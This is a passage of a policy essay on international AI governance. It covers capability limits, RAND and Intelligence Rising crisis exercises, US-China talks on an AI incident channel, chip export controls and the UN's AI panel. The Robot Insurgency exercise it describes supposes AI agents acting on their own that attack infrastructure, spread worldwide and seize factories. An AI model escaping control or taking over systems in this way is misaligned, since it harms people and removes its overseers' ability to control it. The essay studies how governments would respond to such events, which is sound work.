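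Governments could instead limit a direct measure of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they got better at understanding and monitoring their models. Better methods would not make such a limit obsolete in the same way, because they lower the loss itself. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

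Outsiders would also need to see the results in time. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's published data included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last was well ahead of the company's best public model. A regulator who tested only released models would have been testing less capable models than Anthropic already had.

Statistics can give fairly quick warning that AI progress is speeding up. In simulations, a method developed by Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. If a real acceleration began in 10 of every 100 periods checked, and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms. Officials could use such an alarm to start an investigation, but it would be a poor trigger for automatic restrictions.

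Governments can also avoid the slowest part of treaty-making. An American president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect the day they signed it. But governments can still delay applying a rule after they pass it, as the EU has done with parts of its AI Act.

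Quick agreements are also easier to abandon. The United States, Iran and five other powers reached the 2015 nuclear deal as a political commitment, about 20 months after an interim agreement. The Senate never voted on it as a treaty, and President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. A similar AI agreement could take effect before its technical limits were out of date, but China would have to consider whether the next American president would keep it.

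## What crisis exercises show

The treaties in those statistics took months or years to negotiate. In an AI emergency, officials might have only hours to act, with poor information and rivals making their own decisions at the same time. Researchers use crisis exercises to study how people behave in such conditions.

A facilitator describes the situation, the players decide what to do or recommend, and the facilitator then tells them what happened next. Some exercises follow a script, so every group faces the same crisis and their discussions are easier to compare, but players cannot improve the outcome. In others, rival teams affect one another and the facilitator judges the results of their moves. Players then see the consequences of their choices, but every game is different and much depends on the facilitator. In both kinds, organisers mostly take written notes on what people said and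 did, so the results are more like interviews than measurements.

### A race to AGI in an afternoon

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from offering a treaty to blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some of these choices secret. When a team releases the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

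*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. The findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. Each facilitator listed the lessons they remembered, with the help of notes, and the group then sorted the lists into themes. The facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the games, so they can say what happened often, but not exactly how often.

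Government teams were usually slow. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching AGI. Others took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. The game's rules explain part of this. The designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although real progress later came closer to the game's pace than they had thought it would. Governments could take only two policy actions in two years, so they would look slow whoever played them.

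Teams typically formed blocs along national lines. The players for China's government and its technology company spent most turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. American companies generally sided with Washington but were more likely than the Chinese company to act without their government's knowledge. However, most players were guessing how Chinese officials and managers would behave. The facilitators ran 28 of the 43 games in Britain or the United States, eight online and none in China. The same problem affects their finding that teams in Chinese roles took safety at least as seriously as those in American roles.

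Teams agreed to slow down or to build AGI jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. This fits the models of repeated rivalry, in which players stop cooperating once they know which round is the last. But workshop players always know that the game will end soon, whereas governments would be in that position only if they expected AGI to settle the contest for good. The game may therefore exaggerate how often governments would cheat.

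No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the dangers. Players faced no consequences outside the game, and waiting could let a rival win. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone reached AGI, and those games often ended better. A pause may therefore be easier to agree on while AGI is still some years away, as the formal models also suggest.

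In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leading one to stop it from releasing AGI, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. The losing side feared what a rival with AGI would do to it, which is the motive for preventive war that Fearon's theory describes. The facilitators concluded that a good outcome often requires an earlier agreement that both democratic and authoritarian governments will keep their independence, whoever reaches AGI first. They also saw American elections undo agreements, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. They add that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

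Good endings in the game almost always required coordination between rivals. The best chances came from years of building trust, followed by a treaty with strict verification. Coordination mattered partly because the rules make each team that releases AGI roll the dice separately, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If three teams each have an 80% chance of releasing a safe system, the chance that all three systems are safe is 0.8³, or about 51%. The game therefore illustrates the pessimists' premise that a safe transition needs coordination, but it can't test that premise, because the designers assumed much of it.

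### When American players would work with China

The "Day After AGI" exercises run by the research organisation RAND are shorter and follow a script. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, usually as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. They then learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again.

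Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts look for the judgements it depended on and the tools and plans players wanted. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that across six runs, players often favoured investment in AI and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data.

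Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. They had all received the same briefing, but they disagreed about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain and how dangerous the technology would be. Those two factors distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt.

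The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities that leaves 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs. In the first turn, what players wanted to do about China depended on whom they suspected:

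| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

A government that mobilised against China in the Taiwan Strait would find it very hard to get Chinese help against a rogue AI a week later. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China, and players wished a back channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

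This is some evidence that American officials would accept cooperation if a shared danger were large and obvious. But the facilitator had told them for certain what the danger was, and they did not have to persuade a Chinese team. A real Chinese government might suspect that the AI was an American weapon.

American and Chinese experts role-played a similar problem in an unofficial dialogue, which an official described to DefenseScoop (2024). In the scenario, a weapon's algorithm makes a mistake and kills another country's pilot. The participants quickly recognised that neither government would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. The official thought each side would assume the attack was deliberate unless the military had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. A back channel would therefore be of limited use if governments could only send assurances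 through it.

The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) held an exercise in Dalian, China, in 2026 about an AI failure that disrupts shipping and trade across borders. Players' concern rose sharply from the second round, and they had to respond before they had worked out the cause. The scenario named no AI provider or current regional dispute. Leaving these out may make it easier for rivals to practise together, but it also removes much of the suspicion that would make a real crisis difficult.

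### What players found missing

Players in several countries found that they could not check what an AI system could do. In Two Moonshots, they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

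European officials had the same difficulty in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet facing criminals who were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting a failure of its own. It also depended on the company for information about the risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had.

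The European players had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help. Players did see the crisis as a chance to win funding and political support for lasting preparations, which is the effect optimists expect accidents to have. But an exercise ends before anyone has to provide the funding, so it can't show whether governments would follow through.

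Other gaps were more about authority and organisation than technical knowledge. Robot Insurgency players wanted to shut down the most dangerous robots, vehicles and utilities without shutting down everything, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that make and run them. In two runs, players also disagreed about whether the public should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous.

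FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that an observer at a NATO exercise run from Poland said ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some players joined remotely from their own countries and had trouble coordinating across time zones. Even allies who want to cooperate can evidently fail to do so in time, so slow decisions should not be blamed on rivalry alone.

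In the Viral Uplift exercise, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, a question on which Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with supporters of nonproliferation. Early warning would help under either policy, and a government can start building it without a rival's consent.

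A Canadian exercise dealt more directly with international cooperation. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible futures for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, conclude that rival AI powers will probably have to cooperate, and that if the leading powers are unwilling for now, other governments should lay the foundations of an agreement that those powers could join later.

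The workshop was closer to a seminar than to a crisis exercise. The organisers had sent participants a background paper describing the scenarios, and the report combines what participants said with published research. The report is therefore better evidence of what informed people recommend than of what they would do in an emergency.

### How much weight the results can bear

Exercises are most useful when they reveal that something is missing, because other people can then check, for example, whether the American government has a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI. A written plan can promise that officials will work with AI companies without saying who would call them, but players notice the omission as soon as they need to make the call. Players may sometimes not know about a secret capability or another department's plan, but a tool that senior officials have never heard of would not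 help them much in the first hours of a crisis.

Exercises are much weaker evidence of what leaders would choose. Designers pick scenarios dramatic enough to be worth discussing, so we can't infer how likely a disaster is from the number of games that end in one. The players are mostly Western, and many have a professional interest in AI. In Robot Insurgency, current or former American officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. One run had nine junior analysts among its 12 players, while another had only current or former officials. Smith and colleagues do not compare the officials' choices with the analysts', so we can't tell whether experience in government made a difference.

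Exercises have no real stakes, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Players may be more reckless because nobody dies if they release an unsafe AI. They may also cooperate more readily because they don't have to defend a deal with China to Congress or risk losing an election over it. Real leaders might therefore be less willing to work with Beijing than the Robot Insurgency players were, and more willing to delay AGI than the *Intelligence Rising* teams were.

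### Whether practice improves decisions

The published results do not show whether exercises make officials better at handling AI crises. If they do, governments could increase their capacity to govern quite cheaply. RAND designed its exercises so that new players could take part without preparation, and it ran Robot Insurgency with different participants each time. Its analysts may have learned a great deal from hundreds of runs, but an official who attends once gets two hours of practice. Smith and colleagues planned later runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have a ready-made plan to criticise. Those runs could show whether better tools help, but they would not measure the effect of practice.

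The *Intelligence Rising* facilitators noticed that players in later years knew more about AI risk and were more confident in their roles than earlier players. These were mostly different people, who arrived knowing more because AI had become a bigger public issue. The facilitators also saw some players change their beliefs about AI during a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present this as an impression and did not test whether those players later made better decisions.

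CSIS's *Red Kraken* gives a small indication of how much people learn within a single exercise. It describes a July 2026 session in which members of the US House of Representatives played Washington during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. Each side distributed tokens among ten targets in American transport and logistics, and won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side. Over three moves, the agent shifted from ports to logistics software and then to the data inside that software, while the American team kept leaving important systems exposed.

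The rules made it hard for the Americans to do well, because the agent chose its targets in response to their defences. If each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two on every target, the agent would need five tokens to win each target and could win four targets. The result is poor evidence that the politicians failed to learn. A game without Chinese officials also can't establish CSIS's view that the agent is effective at mimicking Beijing.

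A proper test would randomly assign some officials to take part in several exercises and others to read a briefing on the same material. Some months later, both groups would face a new scenario, and judges who did not know which group was which would score their decisions. The judges could consider how soon each group worked out who had authority to act, and whether it chose steps that would still make sense if its first guess about the cause was wrong. The Dalian organisers showed how to collect some of the data needed by having every player record, in each round, how concerned they were and what they thought the cause was.

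Without such a test, the case for practice depends on benefits that are plausible but unmeasured. Officials who have practiced together know whom to call in a crisis, and governments can fill the gaps they find during an exercise. But the contacts may not last, because a new American president replaces most of the Principals Committee. Each administration would have to train its officials again, though a plan or a tested back channel could survive the change.

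## What the United States, China and the UN have agreed on AI

Players in RAND's exercises wished that the United States already had a back channel to Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create one for AI incidents. This is the most practical step on AI they have agreed to so far, but neither has accepted an obligation to use the channel.

Governments can agree on words, channels or binding duties. Words express a shared aim, such as keeping humans in control of AI. A channel lets officials talk or warn each other but doesn't require them to. A binding duty specifies what a government must do or avoid, so others can identify a breach. The US-Soviet hotline of 1963 was a channel, while the test ban agreed later that summer imposed a duty. Governments can still break their duties, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention, but words and channels commit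 them to very little in the first place.

### Words before 2026

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement, which China signed. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from India's summit in February 2026, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Like the documents from the earlier summits, it was voluntary. It had about three times as many supporters as the Bletchley declaration but covered catastrophic risks much less.

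American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify human control, and their governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

The United States has signed one binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024. But the United States has not ratified it, China has not joined it, and it does not cover national defence.

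### Beijing reopens the talks

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda.

Liu (2026) explains in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington's account of the summit emphasised practical deals, while Beijing's emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity can help rivals start talking, but it becomes a problem once one of them wants to check whether the other has kept its word.

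The summit also changed who runs the AI talks. Diplomats and science officials had led the 2024 talks, but trade negotiators mainly coordinated the new ones, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The trade teams already met often, so this gave AI a fairly stable place on the agenda and the attention of powerful officials, including the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But it also put AI safety into the same negotiations as tariffs, farm exports and chips. Either government could now hold up the safety talks to win concessions on those other issues.

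The United States and China held their first AI talks under Trump in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). When Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, he focused on setting up an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

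### Two texts from Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the Chinese wording.

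| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

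The American and Chinese texts agree on the main points. The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This could cause confusion in an emergency. If someone read "super intelligence" in the narrower sense that researchers use, the American description of the channel would exclude accidents with all current models.

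More seriously, neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to send a warning, names the offices that would handle one or sets a deadline. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

According to China's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The lists do not explain how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel. If a drone killed a foreign pilot because of a software error, as in the scenario from the unofficial dialogue described earlier, officials might first have to decide which channel to use.

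CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, whose work on the AI race appeared earlier, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Trump had told reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins."

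### Three accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the next meeting, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

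Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI have appeared:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions or describe this as something Trump agreed to.
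- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He called this very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent's account describes by far the strongest agreement, but his wording varied. He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An agreement covering any decision would bar a drone from choosing a target without a person, while one covering only major operations would let one officer order an attack and leave thousands of individual decisions to software. Human involvement could also mean anything from checking the evidence to pressing a button when a machine recommends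 it.

Bessent may be right even though the Chinese account does not mention an agreement, since leaders often discuss more than their governments publish and he had travelled to China for the meeting. But a Chinese official accused of breaking the Shenzhen agreement could reply that China had never announced one. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is better evidence of a shared commitment because it appeared in both governments' accounts, although it covers fewer weapons.

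On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress superintelligence, and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position. The two positions are closer than the headline makes them sound, because Xi did not propose a specific rule either, and Trump may accept a narrow understanding with Beijing while rejecting general rules for companies. But his remarks make it less likely that "minimum guardrails" will include limits on how American companies train or release their models.

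### Controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need a licence for chips above certain performance limits, and the rules also cover chipmaking equipment and many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The policy has changed repeatedly. In December 2025, for example, Trump agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

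On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Under the earlier rules, a company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad to train a model. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, though Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to develop their own.

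He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to keep their lead. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that a few weeks earlier Washington had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If each government sees the other's models as a threat, officials may use the incident channel mainly for accusations.

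China also has export controls. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that require an export licence. The Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still publish many of their models for anyone to download.

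These controls do not rule out an agreement on safety. The United States and its allies embargoed exports of strategic technology to the Soviet Union from 1950 until after the Cold War, yet the superpowers signed the test ban and the INF Treaty in those years. Export licensing could even help, because it gives officials practice in tracking technology they might later want to keep from terrorists. But licensing does little to stop a dangerous model from spreading once its developer has published it.

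The greater difficulty is that the two countries want opposite things from chip policy. American officials see the restrictions as protection for their lead, while China wants the chips or a way to replace them. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why China should help make AI safer on terms that keep it behind. In the race models, a larger lead improves safety only if it does not add too much hostility.

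### The missing November round and the Miami summit

By 5 December, no public reports indicated that the dialogue had held its November round, though it may have met privately. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But part of an hour-long meeting between presidents is a poor substitute for experts comparing how they test models. If the experts did not meet, the governments missed a date that appears in the Chinese text, one of the few commitments they had to meet in the dialogue's first two months.

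The two leaders could have another chance at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a publication prepared for the event, lists support for "super intelligence" under the theme of innovation. That suggests more interest in promoting AI than in limiting it.

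The G20 may matter less than the conversation between Trump and Xi. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Washington had hollowed out the group's agenda. The two leaders will also have urgent business besides AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

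### What the UN can do

The United States used to be more willing to work on AI through the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding American resolution on safe AI without a vote, and China co-sponsored it. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, also non-binding, on helping poorer countries develop AI, and the United States co-sponsored that one.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and researchers. Both deal only with non-military AI.

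The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. American researchers still sit on it, alongside Chinese ones. But the US government, which has authority over most of the leading AI companies, has no obligation to cooperate with the panel.

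The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, about five months after its appointment, and governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the same month. The panel may assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but its reports must not prescribe policy. It can also write shorter briefs on urgent subjects, and has produced one on the July break-in. It cannot inspect data centres or make companies hand over records, so it depends on published research and whatever developers choose to share. The Geneva meeting could not adopt rules. Its chairs summarise the discussion, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

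A shared assessment could still help. Chatham House's fourth barrier was the loss of agreed evidence, and a panel with members from rival countries is one way to begin restoring it. If scientists from both the United States and China endorsed a finding of serious danger, neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. In a stag hunt, that could bring the two governments' estimates of the shared danger closer together. But the effect would be small if American officials ignored the panel because it belongs to the UN.

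The UN's climate panel offers a rough idea of what to expect. Governments created it in 1988 and adopted a climate convention in 1992, two years after its first report. Binding targets for cutting emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005 without the United States. A scientific panel can therefore help start negotiations quite quickly, but the binding targets took effect 17 years after the panel was created, which is a long time when AI may change greatly in two or three.

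The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News. The Council is the only UN body that can impose legal obligations on every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could act on AI only after the two countries had agreed.

### Two readings of the record

A sceptic would say that the United States and China have agreed on ways to communicate but have taken on no obligations. Either government could ignore a serious AI accident without breaking any commitment it has published. The only agreement that might restrict what the two militaries do is known only from one side's account, which exists in several versions.

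China's past use of channels supports this reading. It cancelled several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channels failed when relations were at their worst, which is also when an AI incident would be hardest to explain. The American commitment is also uncertain, because a future president could abandon a dialogue that rests on two press statements.

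A more hopeful reading is that these are first steps like those that preceded arms control. The hotline came before any limit on nuclear weapons, and rivals agreed to it because they gave up little by doing so. In 2026 the two governments went from having no talks on AI to agreeing on an incident channel in about four months. Trump and Xi still met three days after the new chip restrictions, which is some evidence that the relationship can survive a dispute over AI, although both leaders also had trade deals to protect.

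However, the AI channel is less promising than the comparison with 1963 makes it look. The test ban came less than two months after the hotline agreement, but negotiators had already worked on the ban for years. The United States and China are not known to be negotiating any limit on AI. The hotline agreement also specified the cable routes and the equipment at each end, and the link was working 71 days after the signing. On 5 December 2026, 71 days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, there was no public sign that the AI channel was working.

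The record so far does little to settle the dispute, because governments would begin with easy measures whether they wanted only good publicity or were preparing for real limits. A joint text that requires each side to report certain incidents would be a better test of their intentions. It could cover any AI system that escapes its developer's control and enters computers in another country, give governments 24 hours to send a first warning, and name offices that answer at any hour. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, is a precedent.

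This could require Washington to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure at an American company before investigators understood it, and Beijing to do the same for a Chinese company. Neither government would have much reason to accept that just for publicity.

An invented example shows how much more such a text would reveal. Suppose someone thinks the two readings are equally likely. They put the chance of talks and a channel at 90% if the hopeful reading is right and 70% if the sceptical one is. What has happened so far should then raise their confidence in the hopeful reading only from 50% to 56%. Suppose they also put the chance of a reporting duty within a year at 40% on the hopeful reading and 5% on the sceptical one. If the governments adopted one, the person's confidence should rise to about 91%. If the year passed without one, it should fall only to about 45%, because even serious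 negotiations often take longer.

The two governments would also need to use the channel. A joint drill would show whether the right people answer, but a warning about a real accident would be more convincing, especially if it reached the other capital before journalists found out. In Miami, Trump and Xi could announce a reporting duty without the Senate's approval if they present it as an executive agreement or a political commitment. The trade truce is due to expire less than four weeks later, so they may well spend most of their time on tariffs.

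## How governments oversee AI companies and responded to the July 2026 break-in

Before the US or Chinese government can warn the other about an AI accident, its officials usually have to hear about it from a company. Domestic laws and agencies determine whether they hear in time and whether they can order the company to act. The July 2026 break-in at the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face tested those laws and agencies in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

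### Public money and company money

Chatham House is right that companies vastly outspend the agencies that oversee them, but its estimate of $527 billion for cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is too low. Early in the year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect a combined $490 billion to $520 billion, and that total excludes Microsoft.

Chatham House also compared Britain's £100 million for its AI institute with a week's spending by a major AI company. OpenAI now appears to spend that much in about 14 hours. The company reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web (November 2026). That implies costs of about $21 billion in 13 weeks, or $1.6 billion a week.

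The €1 billion for enforcing the EU's AI Act is the most doubtful figure. The AI Office, which supervises the largest models, started in 2024 with about €46.5 million. The €1 billion is similar to what the European Commission has announced for promoting the use of AI, so it probably covers much more than enforcement. Chatham House estimates that the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, more than three times the office's starting budget.

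| Body | Approximate resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start; more than 125 staff in 2025, some of whom promote AI | Can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None, so it depends on companies' consent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024; fewer staff than the other two | None, so it depends on companies' consent |

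Britain has built a strong technical team but given it no authority. The government promised an AI law but has concentrated on attracting American investment, according to Chatham House. The American centre has little money and no power to compel companies, though it could be the first such body to need both.

### What the law requires

The EU has the strictest law. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable models in Europe have had to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

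An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed a different part of the act, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay matters much less to people worried about AGI than to job applicants, because it leaves the duties for the largest models in place.

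The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Companies can refuse, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare sees the two directives as a turn towards caution after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

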